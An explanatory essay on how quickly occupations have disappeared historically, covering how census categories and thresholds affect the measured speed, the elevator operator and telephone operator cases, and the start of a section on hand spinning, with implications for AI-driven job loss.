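# How quickly whole occupations have vanished, and what that implies for AI

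## What counts as an occupation vanishing, and how is the speed measured?

An occupation is a category of work, such as carpenter or registered nurse, that a census or statistical office uses to classify jobs. Machines have almost eliminated some occupations, such as hand spinning and elevator operation. These cases have drawn new attention because artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the paid work people do in offices, and forecasters have little other evidence of how quickly it might eliminate an occupation. People disagree about whether the old cases are a fair guide, chiefly because AI may be able to take over most of the tasks in many jobs at the same time.

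The measured speed of an occupation's disappearance depends on what counts as "vanished" and which year the count starts from. Different choices can turn a ten-year disappearance into an eighty-year one.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one of the activities that make up a job, such as taking a patient's blood pressure or writing up the chart. A job is the set of tasks one person performs, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* gives the example of a "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse", a job title that falls under the occupation of registered nurse. US federal agencies must use this classification, and the current version, from 2018, has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups. Eurostat's *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)* (2024) describes the international counterpart,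 which also groups jobs by their tasks and duties.

In a household survey, the coders who assign people to occupations usually have only a few words about each person's main duties and can't ask for more. Many jobs combine two occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tells coders to choose the one that needs the higher skill, and to go by the time spent on each only when the skills are equal, so a sales manager who also sells is counted as a sales manager. If software took over all of that manager's selling, the occupation count would not change unless the employer then needed fewer managers.

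An occupation can also keep its title while its work changes. To account for this, Liu (2025) had a language model write new task descriptions for the US census occupations in each decade from 1850 to 2010. Liu compared these descriptions with patents since the mid-nineteenth century to estimate exposure, the degree to which a technology can do, or greatly speed up, an occupation's tasks.

### How an occupation can end

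In the clearest cases, an occupation vanishes because a machine or program, called a substitute technology, does the work that employers used to pay people to do. Elevator operators are the standard example.

Occupations also end because people stop wanting the product. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen 2016), which traced the occupations of the 1950 US census forward to 2010, gives boardinghouse keepers as an example. Telegraph operators are harder to classify, because technology ended their occupation by making the telegram obsolete. Bessen therefore keeps them separate from automation. That makes sense in a study of automation but less sense in a forecast, since AI could end an occupation either by doing its tasks or by making its product unnecessary. A history that leaves out telegraph operators will undercount the occupations that technology has ended.

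Some cases fall between these categories. When desktop publishing arrived, graphic designers began to compose pages themselves and typesetters lost the work. Airline ticket kiosks shifted work from ticket agents to travellers. Bessen counts neither change as automation, because a person still does the work.

In the last kind of ending, statisticians merge one category into another, and the occupation disappears only from the statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Upcoming occupational and industry aggregations in the May 2017 Occupational Employment Statistics* announced that one line for buyers and purchasing agents would replace three because the survey lacked the information to tell them apart, and no buyer lost a job as a result. Much larger groups have dropped out of the figures in the same way. The 1990 US census counted 523,000 private household workers, but the 2000 census gives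 no number for them because it grouped them with cleaners, childcare workers and others who did similar work elsewhere. Someone who reads the historical series without the notes could wrongly conclude that an occupation of half a million people had vanished.

### When the categories change

Mergers are one of several changes that make census counts of occupations hard to compare over time. The US Census Bureau has rearranged its occupational categories in almost every census since 1850, and drastically in 1910, 1940, 1980 and 2000, according to IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that makes old census returns comparable. Nineteenth-century categories were based largely on workplace, so they might record that someone worked for a railroad but not what the person did there. Until 1940, the census recorded an occupation for anyone "gainfully employed" during the previous year, a phrase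 that enumerators found hard to apply to women, children and seasonal workers. From 1940 it counted people who had worked for pay in a particular week. The 1850 census asked only free males aged 15 and over about their occupations, according to IPUMS's *OCC1950*, so the earliest count leaves out any occupations of women and enslaved people.

To link old occupation lists to new ones, statisticians code a sample of people under both schemes. The resulting table, called a crosswalk, shows where the members of each old category land. The match is inexact. Of the people whom the 1970 census called archivists and curators, 60 percent would have been miscellaneous social scientists in the 1960 scheme and 40 percent would have gone into a leftover professional category. IPUMS assigns the entire occupation to the social scientists because they received the larger share. The long series therefore shows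 people moving from one category to the other even though nobody changed jobs.

IPUMS's *Occupation and Industry Variables* says that a complete reconciliation of the classification schemes "is impossible", and warns in particular against carrying the 1950 categories past 1980. In IPUMS's experience, though, the meanings of occupational titles changed less than historians tend to suppose. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, avoided the classification problem by tracking about 20 broad groups from 1880 to the present, but small occupations disappear inside those groups. A sudden drop in a single small occupation between two censuses is therefore suspect until someone has checked what statisticians did to the category, especially if the drop falls in 1980 or 2000.

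### Three thresholds and four clocks

"Vanished" can reasonably mean that an occupation has lost half its peak employment (the most people it ever employed), that it has lost 90 percent, or that statisticians have dropped it from their classification of occupations. The time this takes can be measured from the invention of the substitute technology, from its maturity (when it does the work reliably and at a competitive cost), from its first large adoption, or from the occupation's peak.

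An invented occupation shows how much the choice affects the measured speed. Suppose a country employs tag writers, who letter price tags for shops by hand. An engineer builds a tag-printing machine in 1900, but until 1925 it jams and costs more than a clerk. The first big store chain installs it in 1935. The number of shops is growing, so the number of tag writers keeps rising until it peaks at 100,000 in 1940. It then halves every ten years, falling to 50,000 in 1950 and about 10,000 in 1973. In 1980, with some 6,000 left, the statistical office moves them into an "all other" line. The table gives the years to disappearance under each pair of choices.

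| Clock starts at | Half of peak gone (1950) | 90 percent gone (1973) | Dropped from the classification (1980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (1900) | 50 | 73 | 80 |
| Maturity (1925) | 25 | 48 | 55 |
| First large adoption (1935) | 15 | 38 | 45 |
| Peak employment (1940) | 10 | 33 | 40 |

Someone can make an occupation's disappearance look slow by counting from the invention of the technology that replaced it, or fast by counting from the occupation's peak, without getting any number wrong.

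A claim about how fast an occupation vanished is worth little unless it gives both a start and an end date. Anyone can read the year of peak employment off a table, but nobody recognises the peak until years afterwards, and a census every ten years locates it only roughly. Starting at the peak also leaves out the years when the machine existed and the occupation was still growing. Invention usually has a date, but much of the wait that follows is engineering and has little to do with employment. Starting when the machine matures comes closest to answering what people want to know about AI, which is how long an occupation lasts once the substitute is good enough and cheap enough. Historians are most likely to disagree about that date, since a machine can be competitive in a large city firm long before it is competitive in a small shop.

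A loss of half is a useful early sign but does not amount to disappearance, and even steeper falls can reverse. Bartenders fell from 0.29 percent of American workers in 1910 to 0.06 percent in 1920, as prohibition closed the bars, but were back at 0.24 percent in 2000. A 90 percent threshold is closer to what most people mean by vanishing.

Removal from the classification is the least informative test of whether an occupation has vanished, because it depends on what surveys can detect. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024) explains that an occupation must be large enough to show up in sample surveys, but sets no fixed cut-off. A small occupation concentrated in one industry or region may keep its entry while a larger one spread thinly across the country loses its own. In the same notice, the Office asked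 the public whether to combine production occupations by common duties, which could remove several entries at once.

Official lists of occupations are also updated infrequently. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, agencies will start using the next American list in 2028, and the Office of Management and Budget plans to review it every ten years after that. An occupation that AI emptied in 2029 could therefore stay on the list until 2038.

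### The half-life

A single number can describe the pace of decline without any threshold. The half-life, a term from physics, is the time an occupation takes to lose half of its employment. If the occupation starts with N0 workers and has a half-life of h years, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(−t/h)

An occupation has shrunk by 90 percent when N(t) is a tenth of N0. Then 2^(t/h) = 10, so t = h × log2(10), or about 3.3 half-lives. That is 33 years at a half-life of ten years, as with the tag writers, and ten years at a half-life of three. A loss of 99 percent takes about 6.6 half-lives, which is 66 years at the longer half-life and 20 at the shorter.

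Rearranging the formula gives the half-life from two counts taken t years apart, as t / log2(earlier count / later count). An occupation that shrank from 80,000 to 20,000 workers in thirty years halved twice, so its half-life was fifteen years.

A ten-year half-life means a loss of about 7 percent of the workforce each year, and a three-year half-life a loss of about 21 percent. Some workers leave every year anyway, through retirement or a change of job (attrition), so an employer who does not replace them needs few layoffs to keep up the slower pace. The formula assumes that the yearly rate of loss stays the same, but a real occupation may shrink slowly while the substitute is spreading and then collapse, or it may shrink fast and leave a remnant that lasts for decades. A half-life therefore needs to be given with the dates it covers. Censuses taken every ten years are also too far apart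 to time fast declines. With a half-life of three years, an occupation at its full size in one census would be down to a tenth of it by the next, and the census figures would not show whether the fall had taken ten years or two.

### Falling share and falling numbers

Many long-run studies measure an occupation's share of total employment rather than its number of workers. Deming and colleagues prefer this measure because the labour force changes so much in size and composition. But an occupation's share can fall steeply even if its number of workers stays the same. American employment rose from 39.2 million in 1910 to 129.7 million in 2000, so an occupation with the same number of workers in both years would have lost 70 percent of its share. Labourers outside farming and mining, excluding gardeners, numbered about 3.9 million in both years, but fell from roughly 10 percent of workers to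 3 percent.

Whether we measure an occupation's decline by its numbers or by its share of total employment matters little for rapid collapses and a great deal for slow declines. If total employment doubles every d years, then 1/(half-life of the share) = 1/(half-life of the numbers) + 1/d. Over 1910–2000, d was about 52 years. The number of tag writers halved every ten years, so their share would have halved every 8.4 years. An occupation whose numbers never changed would have had a share that halved every 52 years.

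Retail sales is a recent case. Deming and colleagues report that it fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of American employment between 2013 and 2023. Their abstract calls this a 25 percent decline in retail sales employment, but that figure is the fall in its share. The number of workers fell by 850,000 from on the order of ten million, which is closer to a tenth. The occupation's half-life is about 25 years by share and sixty years or more by number of workers. The number of workers is the better guide to whether an occupation is vanishing.

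The difference between measuring an occupation's decline by headcount and by share of employment may soon narrow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) puts American employment at 170.3 million in 2025, up 10.9 percent in ten years, and projects growth of only 3.5 percent by 2035. An occupation whose headcount stayed the same lost almost 10 percent of its share over the past decade but would lose little more than 3 percent over the next, so a large fall in share would more often mean that the number of workers had fallen too.

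## How many occupations has automation eliminated?

The best-known answer is one. Many of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010, but the economist James Bessen could attribute only the elevator operator's disappearance largely to automation. He reports this in a paragraph and a footnote of a paper mostly about how computers have affected employment since 1980.

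### How Bessen counted

IPUMS had already matched each 1950 occupation to the census lists of 1990 and 2010, and Bessen examined every 1950 occupation that had changed its name or joined a broader category. He did not count workers, so he considered an occupation only if it had lost its own line in the statistics.

The paper judged causes informally. It gives one example for each of its three causes (falling demand, obsolescence and automation), but no rule for how much of a decline machines must explain before automation counts as the main cause. *False Alarmism* (2017), a review of American occupations from 1850 to 2015, was more systematic. It coded each occupation in each decade by whether technology or something else had probably made it grow or shrink. Those codes are also judgements, but they cover occupations that shrank as well as those that disappeared.

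Bessen's paper gives no total for the occupations that had gone. Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950*, crediting the news site Quartz, lists 32 lost to falling demand, five to obsolescence and one to automation. If that tally is right, about one in seven of the 1950 occupations had gone, six of them because of technology of some kind. Press accounts, including Quartz's, also tend to give the number of 1950 occupations as 270, while the paper gives 271. Bessen used 270 himself in a September 2016 column, where he wrote more cautiously that "it appears" automation eliminated only one.

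### The elevator operator

Early elevator operators drove the car. They stopped it level with each floor by hand, opened and closed the doors, and sometimes made mistakes.

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, describes an 1891 elevator design with a button in the car for every floor. In 1897 John Ihlder, an engineer at the elevator maker Otis, applied for a patent on a car that stopped by itself at the chosen floor. A chain from the motor turned a drum in step with the car's travel, and electrical contacts on the drum stopped the car. The car could not move while a door was open. Elevator World reports that Otis sold elevators of this type for private houses from 1898 and told buyers that "a child can operate the car with entire safety".

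*Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), an American public radio story, gives the usual account of how the public responded to driverless elevators. In this account, the driverless elevator arrived in 1900, riders stepped in, saw no operator and walked out again, and more than fifty years passed before the public felt comfortable with it.

Fear explains less of that delay than the radio version suggests. The first automatic elevators suited houses and small apartment buildings, according to Elevator World. Tall office buildings have several fast cars, so an automatic system must assign each call to one of them. In 1925 Otis engineers applied for a patent on a system that could do this without operators, but riders still had to open the doors by hand. The engineers were reluctant to remove operators from large buildings with fast cars. In another of their designs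 that year, the car stopped automatically, but an operator pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car.

The missing pieces came around 1950. The Otis engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, though that "first" must exclude push-button elevators in houses. Time's *Goods & Services* column reported Otis's claim that its new system in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, made push-button cars practical in busy offices for the first time. The system cost only 2.5 percent more to install than cars with operators, and a landlord could presumably recover the difference quickly in saved wages. So automatic elevators became a mature substitute for operators in office buildings about half a century after the usual story's starting date.

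The Census Bureau's historical series runs from 1900 to 1970 and counts people in the labour force, including those out of work.

| Census year | Elevator operators |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

The early figures for elevator operators are partly reconstructed. According to *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950*, statisticians adjusted older censuses to the 1950 definitions and estimated what was missing. The broad trend is still clear enough. Between 1920 and 1950 the number of operators more than doubled, even as elevator makers automated most of the skilled part of the job, the driving and levelling.

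Strikes gave landlords a reason to want automatic elevators. New York's building workers formed a union in 1934 and struck that year and again in 1936, according to 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*. In September 1945 they struck for six days. Time reported that 15,000 elevator operators and other building staff were on strike in Manhattan, and that the Empire State Building was among the skyscrapers affected. *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945), in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, reported that 250,000 clothing workers were idle because they would not cross the picket lines or climb dozens of flights of stairs. About 1.5 million people stayed away from work, according to the union's history.

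Henn treats this strike as the turning point, after which building owners demanded a change and the industry ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers pressing the buttons. The dates fit this account only loosely, since the census counted more operators in 1950 than in 1940 and the Dallas elevator came five years after the strike. Landlords had had a motive to replace operators since the 1930s, but until about 1950 they had no machine that could handle a busy office building.

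In the early 1950s, some people in the trade still doubted that automatic elevators would soon replace operators. Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, thought operatorless cars "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic, according to Gray's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* in Elevator World. In May 1950 he applied for a patent on a system that moved the operators to a lobby console, where they would watch each car by closed-circuit television. In 1952 operators told a Philadelphia newspaper that automatic elevators would not replace them for many years.

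Riders' distrust did delay the loss of operators' jobs by years. For part of the 1950s, landlords paid operators to sit in elevators that could already run without them. In 1954 the manufacturer Westinghouse fitted a New York office building with an elevator that played recorded instructions to nervous passengers. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a *New Yorker* article from the time saying that most elevators in big new buildings were automatic, but that operators would run them until owners thought their tenants brave enough to press the buttons.

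The decline then sped up. The census count fell by about a fifth in the 1950s and by more than half in the 1960s. On consistent definitions, which put the 1950 figure at 94,000, the half-life was about 35 years in the 1950s and a little over nine in the 1960s. The decline was faster in New York. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a news item reposted by Realtime 1960s, reports the union president's estimate that the number of operators in the city had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000, a half-life of about seven years. If the union and the census were counting the same people, New York had more than a third of the country's operators in 1950 and accounted for most of the early losses.

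Elevator operators had lost half their peak employment by about 1966, 66 years after the driverless elevator that is usually cited and 16 years after the first one in an office building. The series ends in 1970 with 37,000 operators, 62 percent below the peak. At the pace of the 1960s, the decline would have reached 90 percent in the late 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *When You Need a Lift* fits that estimate. It reports that perhaps five or six buildings in Los Angeles still had operators in 1991, and that one operator was finishing a forty-year career in the job.

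### What the count leaves out

Telephone operators are the most obvious omission. The Census Bureau counted 420,000 in 1970, and about 3,500 remained in 2025, a fall of more than 99 percent. That loss is more than four times the peak number of elevator operators. But telephone operators kept their own category, so they aren't counted as eliminated. Bessen mentions them only as a case of partial automation, in which receptionists took over some of the work.

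Bessen's count also depends on its starting date. It begins with the 1950 list, so it leaves out occupations that machines had already eliminated, such as hand spinning. Other occupations were still on the list but well past their peak. The Census Bureau counted 165,000 boardinghouse keepers in 1910, 30,000 in 1950 and 7,000 in 1970. Telegraph operators fell from 75,000 in 1920 to 36,000 in 1950. These are two of Bessen's three examples, and at least half of their decline came before 1950. Blacksmiths, whom the 1950 census grouped with forgemen and hammermen, fell from 238,000 in 1910 to 60,000 in 1950. A count that began in 1910 would include more vanished occupations than Bessen's, although automation would not explain all of them. Blacksmiths, for example, lost much of their work because cars replaced horses.

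Some jobs also never had their own entry in the census. The 1950 census put 6.6 million factory and other machine workers into a single leftover category, operatives "not elsewhere classified", and divided them by industry without recording which machine they ran. A similar category held 3.2 million clerical workers. Together the two categories made up about one in six of the labour force. New equipment could have eliminated dozens of specialised factory and office jobs within them without changing the list of occupations.

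Merged categories also make it hard to judge why an occupation disappeared from the census. The Census Bureau counted 52,000 textile spinners in 1960, but its 1970 classification has no line for them. The list alone can't show whether automation eliminated the job or the Bureau merged it into another category.

"Only one" therefore counts only the occupations that were large enough to have a census line in 1950 and had lost it by 2010, mainly because machines took over the work. A count of the 1950 occupations that have since lost nine-tenths of their workers, mainly because of technology, would include at least elevator, telephone and telegraph operators.

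### Partial and complete automation

Bessen made the count to support a distinction between complete automation, in which machines take over all the work of an occupation, and partial automation, in which they take over some of its tasks or cut the time those tasks need. Complete automation necessarily reduces employment in the occupation, but partial automation may raise it, because a cheaper product can sell in much larger quantities. Bessen points to weavers and bank tellers, whose numbers grew while machines took over parts of their work. There was a great deal of automation from 1950 to 2010, and Bessen considers almost all of it partial.

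Bessen's finding is a good answer to people who read a forecast about tasks as a forecast about occupations. His main target was a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they had assessed 70 occupations and judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 of them, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Bessen pointed out in 2016 that none of the 37 had been completely automated. This suggests that the researchers had misjudged the technology or overlooked obstacles to using it, but it is weak evidence that the 37 occupations were safe, because only three years had passed. There were still 77,000 elevator operators ten years after the Dallas installation.

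The distinction between full and partial automation is much less useful for estimating how many people will lose their jobs. An occupation that has doubled in size and one that has lost 99 percent of its workers can both count as partially automated. It made little difference to a telephone operator looking for work that a few thousand others still had jobs.

The count also doesn't help much with timing. Freund and Mann, in a recent paper on AI and earnings, write that automation has historically changed the tasks within jobs long before it eliminated the jobs. Elevator operators fit that pattern, but their case shows why it offers limited comfort. Their employment rose for thirty years alongside partial automation, with no sign in the figures that the job would disappear. The engineering that made operators more productive in the 1920s made them unnecessary in the 1950s, once it was combined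 with automatic doors and a way to coordinate the cars.

Bessen acknowledged in the 2016 column that new AI technologies "might have a different effect" from earlier computers. In the paper, he expected AI to fully automate no more than a few occupations in the near future, and he later told Charter, a publication about work, that the automation of entire jobs "tends to be a very unrealistic picture". Those are opinions about how complicated jobs are, and a count that stops in 2010 can do little to support or refute them.

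The elevator is also a less clear case of complete automation than its place in the count implies, because riders now do some of the operator's work. Travellers likewise do some of the ticket agent's work at airline kiosks, which Bessen does not count as automation. By 1925 Otis had a design that left the operator little to do besides pressing buttons, working the doors and starting the car. The doors later became automatic, and passengers began pressing the buttons themselves.

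Elevator operators had also provided company and some protection, which landlords did not replace. The 1963 report from New York describes young women who would not board an empty automatic elevator and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were in it. An occupation can therefore end while machines still can't do some of its tasks, as long as customers will do a few of those tasks themselves and accept losing the rest.

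## Why did telephone operators last so long after the automatic exchange?

Automatic exchanges let telephone callers connect their own calls by dialing, so callers, like elevator passengers, took over part of the operator's job. Almon Strowger invented the first automatic exchange in 1889. Yet the census counted more American telephone operators in 1970 than in any earlier census year, and AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, did not convert its last manual exchange until 1978.

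### From invention to the last manual exchange

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, traced the delay through AT&T's archives. Small independent companies were the first to buy Strowger's system, mainly for rural exchanges that could not easily staff a switchboard day and night. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it saved little money and gave no better service than operators. Its engineers began recommending automatic exchanges in 1917, but only for local calls in large cities. Norfolk, Virginia, got AT&T's first dial telephones in November 1919.

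About 32 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Conversions slowed in the Depression and almost stopped during the Second World War, when the government restricted the use of copper. The last exchange to convert served about 2,000 people on Santa Catalina Island, off California. The change took almost ninety years from the invention of the automatic exchange, or about sixty from when AT&T's engineers thought the machines good enough for big cities.

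The number of operators grew for most of that time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, counted telephone-company operators in the individual census returns for 1910 to 1940. The Census Bureau's series covers a longer period and also includes operators of private switchboards, in places such as offices and hotels.

| Census year | Telephone-company operators | All operators |
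|---|---|---|
| 1900 | – | 19,000 |
| 1910 | 73,000 | 98,000 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 190,000 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 249,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 214,000 |
| 1950 | – | 375,000 |
| 1960 | – | 372,000 |
| 1970 | – | 420,000 |

Conversable Economist's *Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020), which draws on an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that telephone companies had 342,000 operators in 1950 and 40,000 in 1984, a half-life of about 11 years. The 1950 figure is probably a little high, because the census found only about 370,000 operators of all kinds that year, which would leave fewer private operators than there were in 1940. The post also mentions another million or so operators at private switchboards in 1950, which can't be right given the census total.

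### What operators did besides connecting calls

In the early decades an operator looked after 50 to 100 customers and knew them by name. According to Conversable Economist, she took messages, made wake-up calls, gave weather reports and sent for the police or a doctor in an emergency.

Operators' work became more specialised as exchanges grew. In a large exchange, an "A" operator watched for the light that meant a caller was waiting, asked for the number and usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other line. At busy times an A operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Other operators set up long-distance connections, looked up numbers, or helped callers who had a wrong number or a faulty line.

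Early automatic exchanges only connected local calls, so AT&T kept some of its operators for long-distance calls, information, emergencies and customers who still had no dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay in replacing operators more to the links between call switching and the rest of AT&T's business than to the variety of tasks operators did. They think that variety explains little of the delay, because AT&T gave tasks such as timing calls and writing tickets to other workers once it had dial equipment.

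### Why AT&T could not just replace the switchboard

Customers' telephones had no dials, so AT&T had to supply new ones. In a large city, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, and nobody could dial a name. AT&T put letters next to the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange.

AT&T also had to print new directories, rewire exchanges or house them in new buildings, and hire people to maintain the machines. It used newspapers, film previews and demonstrations to teach the public to dial, and some customers resented having to dial for themselves. Automatic equipment replaced wages with a large investment, which changed the costs on which the company based its prices, and regulators had to approve any price change. Preparing a single exchange usually took two to three years.

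Feigenbaum and Gross turn this into a model of a firm in which one task, here switching, is part of every activity. Each activity, such as billing, also has a task of its own. The cost of an activity is

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (how many of its two tasks a machine does) − β (only if both tasks use the same method)

Here α/2 is the saving from mechanising one task, and β is the saving from doing both tasks the same way, whether by hand or by machine. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15 (invented values). With both tasks manual, the activity costs 0.85. If the firm mechanises only switching, it gains 0.10 but loses 0.15, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it mechanises both tasks, the cost falls to 0.65. Whenever β is larger than α/2, a firm would refuse a switching machine on its own, even a free one. It will mechanise both tasks at once, but only when the savings cover the cost of all the equipment.

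The model fits AT&T's long wait followed by a broad reorganisation. It explains the first thirty years less well, because AT&T itself blamed the machines in its account of its early tests. Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate how much of the wait came from poor equipment and how much from the difficulty of changing everything around it.

### Why large cities went first

An exchange with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. In a big city, a call might pass through several operators, and each had to learn more switchboard positions as the network grew. The cost of manual service therefore rose faster than the number of customers. In 1930, an AT&T official warned that if growth continued at the same rate, the company would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years.

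Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual switching as roughly proportional to the square of the number of subscribers. If that is right, a city with ten times the subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. Automatic switching could therefore be well established in Chicago decades before it was worth buying in a small town. In 1940, 43.5 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas.

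The order of conversions fits this explanation. By 1940 at least part of the telephone service was automatic in 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the data, 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Conversion was no more likely in cities where more young women had jobs, so a local shortage of workers does not seem to have driven it. Cities where operators had formed a union by 1920 were about nine percentage points more likely to convert by 1940, which recalls the elevator strikes, but population explained far more of the variation. Local managers also decided some of the timing. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, converted in 1939.

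Conversable Economist repeats a different account, in which automatic exchanges also became more expensive per customer as networks grew, so small companies adopted them first. That fits the independent companies before 1919, but within AT&T the larger networks adopted them first.

AT&T's monopoly might have slowed automation. Regulators limited its return on capital, which could have weakened its interest in cutting costs. Feigenbaum and Gross argue instead that the rules encouraged investment, because AT&T could point to new equipment when it asked for higher rates. They add that Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991, so AT&T wasn't unusually slow. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison is little help in judging whether competition would have sped up the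 change.

### What happened when a city converted

Once the preparations were complete, workers took only a few minutes to cut the wires to the old switchboard and connect them to the new equipment. To measure the effect on jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross dated the conversions from AT&T records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,845 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually converted all at once. Of these, 261 had converted by 1940. They compared each converted city, before and after the change, with cities of similar size that had not converted.

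The number of young, white, American-born women working as operators, the group AT&T mostly hired, fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent. Other estimates in the same study point to the lower end of that range. The share of these women who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, against a sample average of 1.15 percent. For operators of all ages, the earlier paper reports a fall of nearly 50 percent, but its estimate is in logarithms and works out closer to 40 percent. AT&T still needed the remaining operators, who tended to be older and more experienced, for long-distance calls and other services.

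High turnover among operators made the change easier for AT&T. Internal company memos put it at up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring permanent staff two years before its conversion would have lost 64 percent of its operators by the time it converted, without laying anyone off. It would have needed temporary operators to keep the switchboard running until then, and AT&T did use them.

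### The women who held the jobs

Some operators did want to stay, and their losses are harder to trace because many women changed their names when they married between censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross linked about 27,000 operators to their census records ten years later by using family trees that genealogists had posted on the website FamilySearch. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

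In cities that did not convert, roughly a quarter of operators still had the job ten years later. Conversion lowered that share by about 8 percentage points, or a third. Women over 25 fared worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those they would otherwise have reached, based on women's typical earnings in each occupation in 1940.

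A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau covers 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices or on private switchboards. The other 27 had no job, and many of those who found one had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

### The women who came after them

Younger women who would once have become operators did better. In cities that converted, later groups of women aged 16 to 25 were as likely to have a job as earlier ones, and no more likely to be in school or married. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 and in restaurant work by 0.8. Much of the secretarial growth came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. *Automation and the Fate of Young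 Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a short summary of the research, reports that women aged 19 to 22 moved into jobs with similar pay, but those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in worse-paid ones.

The estimated change in overall employment is almost zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points. The data are therefore consistent with other employers replacing all of the lost jobs or, just barely, none of them. Growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes full replacement more likely. Young women's employment did fall after conversions in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, so the recovery seems to have depended on other employers wanting to hire.

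### Fast in each city, slow in the country

Nationally, the share of AT&T telephones with dials rose from almost zero to 32 percent during the 1920s, but the number of telephone-company operators also rose, by 35 percent, because people were making many more calls. During the 1930s the dial share almost doubled, and the number of operators fell by only 16 percent. At that rate the number would take about 39 years to halve, although a single city could lose half its young operators overnight. The national decline was slower because conversions were spread over six decades and growth elsewhere made up for many of the losses.

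The occupation as a whole shrank slowly, but who held the jobs changed much faster. Based on the shares that Feigenbaum and Gross report, the number of young, white, American-born women operating telephone-company switchboards fell from about 108,000 in 1930 to 42,000 in 1940, a half-life of around seven years. The number of other operators, most of them older women, rose by almost half. Dial equipment can't account for all of this, since it spread to only another 28 percent of telephones. The Depression presumably made experienced operators less willing to leave, so companies hired fewer beginners.

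The slow decline misled forecasters. In a 1964 book, Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the relative decline of telephone operators might be nearly over, because no machine in the foreseeable future could fully handle person-to-person calls, credit-card calls, emergency calls and several other kinds. Conversable Economist reports that Baker also quoted an AT&T executive who expected to need about as many operators as before, "perhaps more". The census total had risen by 1970, but telephone companies had only about 40,000 operators by 1984.

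The number of telephone operators kept falling after the last manual exchange closed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 46,420, including those outside the telephone industry. The Bureau counted 14,890 in May 2011, and WageDex's *Telephone Operators*, which republishes the Bureau's data, lists 3,430 for May 2025. Employment halved about every six years over this period, faster than the national decline at any earlier stage. Dial switching can't have caused this decline. The operators who remained in 2002 mostly looked up numbers and sorted out billing problems, and online directories and mobile phones had probably begun to make that work unnecessary.

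Comparing those 3,430 people with the 420,000 operators of 1970 exaggerates the fall, because the Bureau now counts switchboard operators separately. WageDex lists 34,280 switchboard operators in May 2025. The two groups total about 37,700, 91 percent below the 1970 figure rather than 99 percent. By this count, the occupation took about a century after the Norfolk conversion to lose nine-tenths of its peak employment.

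## How fast did machines end hand spinning and handloom weaving?

Making cloth takes two main steps, spinning fibre into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. British workers did both by hand in the early 1760s. Within about 25 years, machines had taken over most cotton spinning. Handloom weavers lasted much longer. Their number was still growing 35 years after the invention of the power loom, and the trade collapsed only in the 1830s and 1840s.

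### How many people spun, and what they earned

Nobody counted Britain's hand spinners while there were still many of them, so historians estimate their number by dividing the weight of yarn the country needed by the weight one person could spin. Nearly all the spinners were women and children, who usually worked at home, often between spells of farm work, on fibre that a merchant supplied.

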